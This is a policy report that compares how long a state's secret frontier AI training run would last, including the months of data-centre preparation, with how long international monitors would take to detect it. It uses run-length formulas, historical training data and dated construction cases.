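# Detection Lag for Secret Frontier AI Training Runs Compared with Their Length

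## What is being compared: the run, its preparation and its discovery

The detection lag of a secret AI training run is the time from the start of the secret activity to the first signal that outside monitors recognise as suspicious. It matters because researchers and some policymakers have proposed that states limit very large training runs or report them to one another, and a state that signed such an agreement could still try to train a model in secret. The agreement would offer little protection if that state could finish and use the model before anyone noticed. Judging whether it could requires comparing the length of the secret project with the time it takes to discover, and the result depends heavily on where each count begins.

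### What a large training run consists of

A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model's parameters from data. The parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model responds to an input. They start out close to random, and the computation adjusts them in many small steps. In pretraining, the developer adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next piece of a very large body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the developer runs the model on tasks, scores the results and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

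Rules written for one stage of a model's development may miss another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on pretraining, but acknowledges that agreements might later have to cover post-training (whatever a developer does to the model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) or inference (running the finished model).

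A large run needs thousands of specialised chips, connected by fast links so that they can all work on one model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" only for the use of thousands of AI chips over multiple months, and limits its proposals to activity of that size to leave smaller users alone.

A server with eight Nvidia H100s, a 2022 data-centre chip now commonly used as a yardstick, can draw about ten kilowatts, so each chip with its share of the server uses roughly as much electricity as an average American household. Fifty thousand of them need more than 60 megawatts before cooling. That load requires a substation or an on-site power plant, and a building with the equipment to carry off the heat. A run also needs engineers to keep the machines going, researchers to write and fix the training code, and builders and suppliers,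 who learn at least part of what is happening. Each of these needs leaves traces, many of which appear before training starts.

Analysts measure the size of a run by the total FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers. FLOP suits a rule better than cost or the number of parameters because the number of chips, their speed and the running time together set a maximum for it. Cost changes with prices, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to how long a developer trained the model. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP. Developers have since gone well beyond that.

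Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Ten thousand H100-equivalents at full rated speed would perform 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days, but real runs take longer because they reach only part of the rated speed.

Scher and Thiergart describe the size of a pretraining run, measured in FLOP, as only sometimes a proxy for risk. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year unless the parties lower it.

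### When a run counts as undeclared

An undeclared run is a training run that an agreement forbids, or obliges a state to report, and that the state carries out in secret. The simplest rule bans training a model with more than a stated number of FLOP. The alternative is a duty to report, under which a state may train any model if it declares the run, perhaps after obtaining a licence or passing certain tests. The European Union's AI Act already places such a duty on companies, which must notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP.

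A duty to report is harder to monitor than a ban. Under a ban, monitors only need to prove that a large run took place. Under a duty to report, they must also match the run against the state's declarations, and the state can answer that it made a clerical error or counted two runs as one. Proposals also set widely different size thresholds. One draft treaty would monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a tiny fraction of what Baker and colleagues call large-scale.

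A state can also hide a run in more than one kind of place. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that all computing in known data centres is accounted for and checking that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A hidden data centre has to be built and filled with chips, while a secret run inside a known one may need almost no preparation. This difference matters a great deal for the timing.

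### Whether any such agreement exists

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits the size of training runs or obliges states to report them to one another. The nearest thing is a dialogue between the United States and China, which announced a channel for AI-related incidents and further talks in November after a summit in Washington in September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. In the White House text, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments commit to "exchange views on risks and benefits". On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, named assessing advanced models before deployment and maintaining human oversight as subjects for the talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI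 Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement does not limit AI training. The two leaders are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

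The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary pact between the US government and AI companies (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). It provides for outside audits and monitoring during training, but Mahmood (2026) points out in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that nothing in it legally compels the signatories to act.

Any figure for detection lag is an estimate for a regime that nobody has yet operated. A treaty on training does not look close. Mahmood reports that some US policymakers want to extend the US lead to as much as two years before negotiating with Beijing, while Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The verification tools are also at an early stage. Amodo, a hardware firm with an interest in the tools because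 it builds them, describes pilots and tests on racks of Nvidia chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A large run uses thousands of chips, far more than these tests.

### Four spans on one timeline

The comparison needs four durations. Preparation time is the time a state spends acquiring chips, power and a site before the run can start. Run length is the time from the first training step to the last. Detection lag is the time from the start of the secret activity to the first signal that monitors recognise as suspicious. That start could be the start of preparation or the start of the run, and a figure for detection lag is of little use if it is unclear which is meant. Confirmation time is the time from that first signal to a finding firm enough to act on.

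Detection lag runs until someone recognises the evidence, even if it was collected earlier. If a satellite photographs a building site in month 5 but no analyst sees the picture's significance until month 16, the detection lag is 16 months.

Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^26 FLOP and one party plans to train a model with twice that. It gathers 50,000 H100-equivalents in a new, hidden data centre. At 40 per cent of rated speed, the chips perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes about 10^7 seconds, or close to four months.

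| Month | Event | Span |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The state starts buying chips and preparing the site | |
| 14 | Training starts | Preparation time: 14 months |
| 16 | Monitors recognise a first suspicious signal | Detection lag: 16 months from the start of preparation, 2 from the start of the run |
| 18 | Training ends | Run length: 4 months |
| 21 | Monitors reach a finding firm enough to act on | Confirmation time: 5 months |
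| 24 | The state first puts the model to use | |

An analyst who set the 16-month lag beside the four-month run would conclude that the monitors were hopelessly slow. Another, who counted the lag from the start of the run, would say that they caught it halfway through. Neither comparison is the right one. With every count starting at the beginning of preparation, a firm finding arrives before training ends only if

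detection lag + confirmation time < preparation time + run length.

In the example, the left side is 16 + 5 = 21 months and the right side is 14 + 4 = 18 months, so the monitors make their finding three months after the run ends. If they had recognised their first signal in month 9, they would have made the finding in month 14, just as training was about to begin.

The hiding place also affects this inequality. If the state had used chips it already owned in a known data centre, preparation would have taken almost no time and the right side would be about four months. With a confirmation time of five months, even instant detection would come too late. Monitors would need much faster confirmation, which is one reason to agree on inspections of such sites in advance.

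Nobody knows the detection lag beforehand, so analysts can work with a detection rate, the chance per month that monitors discover a still-hidden project. If that rate were a constant 5 per cent, an invented figure, monitors would have about a 60 per cent chance of discovering the project during its 18 months of preparation and training. If they could see nothing until the run began, the chance would be about 19 per cent. A real rate would vary with the work under way, but the gap between those two figures shows why the estimate depends so much on the months before training.

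### Too late for what

Whether month 21 is too late depends on what the other states wanted to prevent. If they wanted to prevent any forbidden training, their deadline was month 14. If they wanted to prevent a finished model, it was month 18, but developers save copies of a model during training, so a run halted in month 17 still leaves most of a model behind. If they mainly wanted to keep the model out of use, the finding comes three months before the deadline, and the outcome depends on what they can do in that time.

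Wasil and colleagues ask that monitoring give "early and reliable warning signs". "Early" means before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage, and "reliable" means that monitors would be very likely to detect a violation. No date in the table exactly matches this definition of "early". A half-trained model might already be useful to its owner, and developers could be using a finished model in their own research well before outsiders saw any sign of use.

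### The kinds of monitoring

Wasil and colleagues wrote an early survey of how monitors might find violations. They drew on earlier literature and informal interviews with experts, made no claim to be systematic, and offered the result as an initial step. Its lasting use is a sorting of ten methods by the permission each one requires:

- Methods that need no access to the suspected state: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
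- Methods that need access: inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers.
- Methods that rely on the hardware: chips that report their location, or that notify monitors when someone uses them for an unauthorised purpose.

Wasil and colleagues call the methods that need no access "national technical means". In arms control, the phrase usually refers more narrowly to monitoring that a state does from outside without the other side's permission, such as by satellite or signals interception, so whistleblowers don't fit it well.

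Monitors can use compute accounting at a declared data centre, meaning one that a state has reported to the other parties and opened to agreed checks. They check whether the site's reported uses account for all the computing its chips could have done. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few to train a forbidden model, they clear the site. This method cannot be applied to a building that the monitors don't know about.

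Researchers disagree about how much to rely on looking for such buildings. Wasil and colleagues put remote sensing first in their survey and think infrared imaging is particularly promising, because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips. They argue that covert data centres may be hard to find and that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, whereas few firms make advanced chips and monitors could watch that supply chain. Their approach mainly looks for chip diversion, the movement of AI chips from a recorded owner or place to a hidden one. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images as a supplement to methods they consider more robust, including interviews with staff, whistleblower programmes and devices that measure what a cluster of chips is doing.

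The sorting by permission also determines which methods an estimate may include. An estimate for present conditions has to rest on what monitors can learn from outside, because no agreement is in force that gives anyone a right to inspect. An estimate for a future treaty can add inspections from the day the treaty opens the sites. Methods built into the hardware would probably come later. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the great majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development, though they thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

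## Estimating how long the run itself takes

Run length is the easiest of the four durations to estimate, because it depends on only a few physical quantities:

run length = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the training code achieves. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, the same run takes about 289 days.

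Monitors have to guess every input for a hidden cluster. They can set the total FLOP equal to the treaty's threshold, which gives the shortest run that would break the rule. The number of chips is harder to estimate. Monitors who know of only half the chips will expect the run to last twice as long as it does, and will overestimate how much time they have.

The number of chips may also change during the run. The research group Epoch AI judges in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025) that developers can add newly bought chips partway through with some engineering effort. An analyst can account for this by counting chip-days. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-equivalent-days, regardless of how the state schedules them.

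A chip's rated speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the speed of Nvidia's H800 as about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit. At equal utilisation, a developer who can train in 8-bit finishes in about two-thirds of the time it would take in 16-bit.

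### Checking the formula against real runs

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large 2024 model, is a good test because Meta disclosed a lot about it. According to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, Meta trained it for 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI puts the total at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At full rated speed, the chips would have performed about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the implied utilisation is close to 50 per cent.

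However, Epoch AI's *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (2024) lists the same run at 89 days in its table of run lengths, which would imply a utilisation of about 30 per cent. The two figures may differ in how they count pauses and restarts. Monitors should plan with the higher utilisation, since it implies a shorter run and so leaves them less time to detect it.

GPT-4 is a weaker test because OpenAI has not confirmed any of the numbers. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, cites leaked data analysed by the firm SemiAnalysis, which indicate that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s (the Nvidia chip generation before the H100) for 90 to 100 days. With Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives a plausible utilisation of about a third, but the FLOP estimate may itself rest on the leak.

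Chips run below their rated speed mainly because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Hardware failures have a smaller effect. Meta's cluster had 419 failures in 54 days, but Epoch AI estimates that saving progress and recovering from failures took only about 2 per cent of the training time.

The quality of the links between chips therefore substantially affects how long a run takes. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assume 40 per cent utilisation when they estimate what a US national project could train in 100 days. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining at two Chinese companies, because the H800 matches the H100's rated speed but has slower memory and slower links. A state training in secret on whatever chips it could collect would probably do no better. On 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 23 days at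 50 per cent utilisation and 77 days at 15 per cent.

### How long developers have trained their models

Epoch AI's table covers models back to 2010. These entries show how the largest runs have changed, along with two smaller models that took longer:

| Model | Developer | Published | Training FLOP | Run length (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
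| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 (or 54) |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |

Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.2 a year since 2010. For frontier language models since 2020, it estimates a factor of about 1.4 a year (90 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 models that were each among the five largest by training FLOP when released.

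Most of the growth in run length in the table came before GPT-4. If run length had kept growing 1.4-fold a year after GPT-4, xAI would have trained Grok 3 for about 180 days, but the run took half that. Grok 3 used about 17 times as many FLOP as GPT-4 in roughly the same time, so xAI got the increase from more and faster chips. The evidence is thin, but for the very largest models, a constant run length of about three months fits the record since 2023 better than a rising trend does.

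The newest entry in the table dates from July 2025, and the largest runs have kept growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs. With 200,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take nearly five months, so either runs of that size last longer than three months or developers use more than 200,000 chips.

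A secret project may look more like Falcon-180B or EXAONE, which smaller developers trained for four to six months with a small fraction of Grok 3's FLOP, than like Grok 3 itself. A state that has to hide its chips is likely to have fewer of them than a leading company, and training on a smaller cluster takes longer.

Economic theory does not narrow the estimate much. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derived an upper limit on run length from the advantage of waiting for better chips and algorithms. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023), by a student whom Epoch AI researchers mentored, tested the model on 95 real runs. The model's limit ranges from 5.4 to 42.6 months, depending on which kinds of progress it includes. The longest run in the data lasted six months, exceeding only the 5.4-month limit.

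The model did worse at explaining how developers choose a run length. The average run used a chip that was about two and a half years out of date, whereas developers trying to get the most computing per dollar would use recent chips. Developers who trained for longer also did not end up with worse chips, although the theory predicts they should. The student was more than 95 per cent confident that the model does not describe how developers have chosen run lengths.

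The student's rough ceiling was six months for runs before 2030. Epoch AI's table includes longer runs of 296 days for OpenAI Five and 272 days for DreamerV3. Both are game-playing systems that needed few FLOP by current standards, so they are weak evidence about frontier language models, but they show that a developer can keep a training process going for most of a year.

### Why the project lasts longer than its final run

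The formula gives the length of the final run, which produces the model a developer deploys. Developers first run experiments at several scales, generate synthetic data, and train models that they never release. They also do "derisking" runs to expose problems before committing the whole cluster. Berg and Ho suggest that such work may partly explain why OpenAI needed more time and effort than it expected for GPT-4.5.

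Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of their final runs. The final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending in 2024, and for 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two competing Chinese companies. The MiniMax figure depends on a rough estimate for a single video model, and without that family of models it drops to about 12 per cent. Epoch AI estimated the OpenAI figure from press reports of the company's total spending, while the two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange.

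These are shares of spending, which are useful for estimating time because companies pay for chips by the hour, however efficiently the chips are working. Spending therefore roughly tracks how long the chips were occupied. If a secret project did all its work on one hidden cluster in MiniMax's proportions, a 29-day final run would come with about 100 more days of other computing. In OpenAI's proportions, it would come with about 270 more days.

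Both numbers are probably too high for a state that is copying. A company's research budget covers several models and some long-term research, and a latecomer can skip experiments whose results it already knows. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this effect. MiniMax, which trails the leaders, spends a larger share on final runs, but Z.ai also trails them and spends about the same share as OpenAI. A state with an open AI industry could also bring a tested recipe to the hidden site. A reasonable range for total chip time is one to four times that of the final run, or closer to ten times for a state trying to reach the frontier by itself.

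Even the low end of that range can change the result. In the worked example with 50,000 H100-equivalents, the monitors reached a firm finding three months after a four-month run ended. If the state had first needed a little more than three months of experiments on the same chips, the finding would have come before training ended. The final run would then have used about 55 per cent of the chip time, a far higher share than at any of the three companies.

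Reinforcement learning lengthens the final run because the model has to generate long answers before the developer can score them, and chips run at lower utilisation during this work than during pretraining. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, which indicates how little outsiders know about the actual figure.

Suppose a developer uses 80 per cent of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run for pretraining at 40 per cent utilisation, and the rest for reinforcement learning at 10 per cent. On 100,000 H100-equivalents, each part takes about 23 days. The whole run lasts 46 days, compared with 29 if utilisation were 40 per cent throughout. Developers also keep updating a model after the main run, and each update takes more chip time.

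### Why the same capability needs a shorter run each year

Better algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, so an equally capable model can be trained in less time or on fewer chips. Estimates of how fast this requirement falls vary widely, and some of the best-known ones measure something else.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. Both figures are for the price of running a finished model, which also falls when chips get cheaper and when competition reduces profits. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until rivals catch up. Someone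 setting a training threshold needs to know how fast the required training FLOP are falling, and should not use the 13-fold figure for that.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 2- to 6-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict international limits on AI, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the minimum FLOP used to reach each level of capability fell.

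Ho acknowledges that the data are weak. Developers seldom publish their training FLOP, benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and fitting a trend to a handful of models has sometimes produced absurd rates of improvement, such as 30,000-fold a year or more. Ho also thinks that much of the gain comes from better training data, including data generated by stronger models. In an early example, DistilBERT's developers trained a small model to imitate a larger one, and it kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute.

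The rate to use depends on whether a state can learn from the outputs of leading models. If it can, it may follow something like MIRI's catch-up rate, but a state that has to find the improvements itself will progress more slowly.

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP when a treaty takes effect, and a state has 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents. A run started then would take 289 days. If the requirement falls 3-fold a year, a run started one year later would take 96 days, and one started two years later would take 32. If it falls 10-fold a year, those runs would take 29 days and three days.

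If the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, the state breaks no rule by training such a model after the first year, because the run then needs less compute than the limit. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of MIRI gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for the fall in required compute, and argues that the necessary cluster eventually becomes so small that nobody monitors it. Barnett therefore argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on AI research as well.

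More ordinary models pass a fixed compute threshold every year. Epoch AI projects that developers will have trained tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Monitors would have many more permitted runs to check, while equally capable models would fall below the threshold.

Larger clusters shorten runs too. According to Ben Cottier of Epoch AI (2026), the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the time the record-holding site needs for a run of fixed size halves every seven months. A hidden site would be well behind the record, but it would benefit from the same faster chips if the state could get them.

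### Run length by size of run and cluster

The table below assumes 40 per cent utilisation and covers the final run alone. The time at any other utilisation is the entry multiplied by 40 and divided by the new percentage. Few developers would start a run that takes years, so the longest entries effectively mean that the cluster is too small. If a cluster is large enough to finish in a few days, the run ends before monitors could react to any sign of it, so they have to rely on what they learn before training starts. The experiments and reinforcement learning around such a short run will probably last longer than the run itself.

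| Run size (FLOP) | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 29 days | 6 days | 3 days | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 10^26 | 289 days | 58 days | 29 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 7.9 years | 19 months | 289 days | 58 days | 29 days |
| 10^28 | 79 years | 16 years | 7.9 years | 19 months | 289 days |

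## Estimating the months of preparation before the run

Monitors would struggle to notice a hidden run that lasts only a month, and even more to prove it, but they have much longer if the state has to build the cluster first. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, takes around two years to build, and the finished site could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. On those figures, construction takes about 24 times as long as training, so monitors have the best chance of discovering the project during construction.

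Preparation time depends mostly on what the state already has, but the argument assumes that it starts with an empty site. In 2024 xAI had 100,000 chips running in a former factory little more than four months after work began there, and in 2026 a working cluster of more than 220,000 chips passed from one AI company to another in about a month.

### The steps before the first training run

A new data centre needs a site and, normally, permits. Good figures for this stage are scarce. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates how quickly ten countries can bring a data centre into operation, but leaves out early planning and land permits because developers seldom publish the dates. The telecoms company Colt opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land, though that period also includes construction and getting power. A government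 that builds in secret could waive its own permits, so an analyst should probably allow little time for them.

Builders then clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, roof and clad it, install cooling and electrical equipment, test the site, and switch it on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning.

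The first buildings at Abilene went up faster than any others the data firm Cleanview had measured, with thousands of people working around the clock, according to its *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The table combines Cleanview's dates with those in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Step at Abilene | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the land and preparing the ground | June to September 2024 | 3 |
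| Raising the first building shell | September to December 2024 | 3 |
| Cooling, electrical and interior work, up to the first chip deliveries | December 2024 to June 2025 | 6 |
| Delivering, installing and testing the chips | June to September 2025 | 3 |
| Building the on-site gas power plant, from the first turbine order | December 2024 to January 2026 | 13 |

The stages in the first four rows follow one another and add up to about 15 months. Construction of the power plant overlapped with the last two stages and finished last. Crusoe, the company developing the Abilene site, could open the first buildings before the plant was finished because a 200-megawatt substation had stood there since 2022. A state that chose a site without a substation would have to add the time to build one.

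Chips usually arrive at the end of construction because they are the most expensive part of a data centre and owners don't want them to sit idle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a gap of about three months between a chip's sale and its first use. A state that had to collect chips in small lots might start buying them long before it broke ground, so counting from the start of construction would underestimate its preparation time.

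Epoch AI assumes that American sites take 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, and it postpones the date if cooling or power equipment is still missing. For Chinese sites, it generally allows three months after the structure is complete. Abilene's first building took about nine months from finished shell to operation, so analysts should treat both rules as minimums for a site still waiting for equipment.

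### Power sets the pace

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to measure the time from the start of a project to its first working phase at 20 American sites. Sites that mainly used their own power plants took 13 months on average, compared with 25 for sites that mainly used the grid. The building work is much the same in both cases, so most of the difference probably comes from the wait for a grid connection. They raised their final estimates to 18 and 30 months, partly because the queues are getting longer and partly because Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects.

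Typical times in other countries, averaged over both kinds of power, range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany, with the United Kingdom at 34. The study rates its confidence in its figures outside the United States as moderate to low, and its ten countries do not include China.

Even at a site as closely watched as Abilene, the estimate of preparation time depends on the milestone used. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that OpenAI energised the first phase in 13 months, while by Epoch AI's dates, 16 months passed between the first land clearing and a fully working building. The figures may differ because the first ends when the power was switched on and the second when all the chips were running.

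A government can move its own project to the front of the grid queue, which removes some of the delay that companies face, but it would still need transformers and turbines, which are in short supply. Crusoe ordered its first ten turbines for Abilene in December 2024, and satellite images from late September 2025 showed five in place and five still under construction. Such orders also create records, and Baker and colleagues list suppliers' records among the things that could expose a hidden data centre.

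These commercial times are probably close to the fastest builders can manage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its life, and that a company should be willing to pay double the usual price of electricity to open a year sooner. A secret project would have fewer suppliers and workers to choose from, and any effort to disguise the site would also take time.

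Analysts should estimate preparation time from observed dates, because announced schedules are a poor guide. When Khazna, an Emirati data-centre company, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman in October 2024, it promised operation by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it gave December 2026 for the first phase and announced that the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found from satellite images that even the foundations were unfinished. SynMax, a company that sells construction data, counted nearly 600 projects that were supposed to come online in 2026 and now expects around 200 to do so.

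### Dated cases from ground clearing to operation

The table lists six sites that Epoch AI has tracked through satellite images, permits and company statements. The Chinese entries come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*, and the two Memphis entries from *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*. The last column gives the time each site took to reach 50,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the cluster in the worked example.

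| Site | Work began | First chips running | Months | H100-equivalents at that point | Months to reach 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 127,000 | 16 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 | 19,000 | 34 |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | March 2024 | July 2025 | 15 | 21,000 | 19 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | May 2024 | September 2025 | 17 | 16,000 | not reached (32,000 after 20) |
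| Colossus 1, Memphis | April 2024 | August 2024 | 4 | 25,000 | 4 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 278,000 | 8 |

Some of these dates are inferences. At Ulanqab, Epoch AI set the date three months after a building looked structurally complete. At Horinger, it relied on blurred colours around the cooling tower fans, which suggest that the fans were turning. An error of a month or two either way would not change the pattern.

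The Chinese sites opened their first buildings about as quickly as Abilene did, but those buildings held far fewer H100-equivalents, partly because their chips are less efficient. IT power (the power for the computers, without cooling) is about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at Abilene, 1.4 at Colossus 1 when it opened, 2.1 at Horinger and 5.3 at Zhangbei. Epoch AI believes that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips and that Zhangbei uses the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China.

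Chip efficiency matters because the power supply sets the pace of preparation. A cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents would need about 40 megawatts of IT power at Abilene's ratio of power to computing capacity, 105 at Horinger's and more than 260 at Zhangbei's. A state that cannot get the newest chips needs several times as much electricity for the same run, and usually more buildings for the chips.

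### A new site

People who doubt that a large cluster could be hidden are usually thinking of the biggest sites. The Abilene site covers 875 acres, needs about as much electricity as Seattle, and had around 3,000 people working on it in July 2025. Epoch AI concludes that a project on this scale is substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was.

Construction times also support this side. In November 2025 Epoch AI reported that gigawatt sites could take two years or less to build. Abilene took longer, passing one gigawatt in November 2026, 29 months after the first clearing, by Epoch AI's estimate. Each building there has 147 megawatts of total power, so the site reached that level only when its last two buildings opened. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives schedules of roughly three years for five newer sites in OpenAI's Stargate project, each planned for 1.2 gigawatts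 or more. Among all the sites Epoch AI was tracking at the start of 2026, construction took from just over a year to about 3.6 years (GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026)).

However, a state that wants a single forbidden model does not need a gigawatt of power. One of Abilene's eight buildings holds 127,000 H100-equivalents and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 23 days. The relevant preparation time is therefore the 16 months before the first building opened, and the project would need only a fraction of the land and workers. The gigawatt evidence applies to runs of 10^27 FLOP and above, while the single-building evidence applies to a run just over a 10^26 limit.

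An even smaller site would not obviously be faster to build. Horinger's first building took 20 months and Zhangbei's first three took 17, though each site opened with fewer than 20,000 H100-equivalents. A smaller site might be easier to hide, however. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that concealing a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents is difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They add that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment closely. The case for expecting discovery during construction therefore depends more on how long the work takes than on its size, and building a new site for 50,000 H100-equivalents still gives monitors at least 16 months.

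### A converted building with power

The opposing argument is that a government could avoid building a new site by gathering its chips in an industrial plant that already draws a lot of electricity and taking over the plant's buildings and substation.

Colossus 1 shows how much time an existing building can save. xAI's contractors began work on 24 April 2024 by adding a road beside a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. The building held 25,000 working H100s by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September, 131 days after work began. xAI puts the total at 122 days and had reportedly been told to expect two years.

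It is a weaker example for the other half of the argument, because the factory's existing substation could supply only 8 megawatts, and 100,000 H100s with their servers need about 140. xAI filled the gap with mobile gas turbines, some of which it ran before it had air permits, while the local utility prepared a new substation. The turbines made the quick conversion conspicuous, and by April 2025 an aircraft had photographed 35 of them at a site with permits for 15.

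Colossus 2 followed the same method, using an existing building and new gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. It opened after eight months with 278,000 H100-equivalents and had about 950 megawatts of IT power within 16 months of the first clearing. That is little more than half the time Abilene needed to reach a similar size.

A state that used a factory with a large grid connection would not need turbines, but it would still have to install cooling, racks and networking. Although none of the dated cases started that way, Epoch AI allows three to five months to fit out a finished building, which suggests how long this work would take. The grid connection alone would therefore not bring preparation much below the four months at Colossus 1, though it would remove the most visible part of the work.

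Suitable sites are fairly common. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The average mine has 75 megawatts, enough for about 50,000 H100s, not counting power for cooling. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw heavy loads day and night. The Foxconn plant at Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has planned a small data centre, already has a connected substation.

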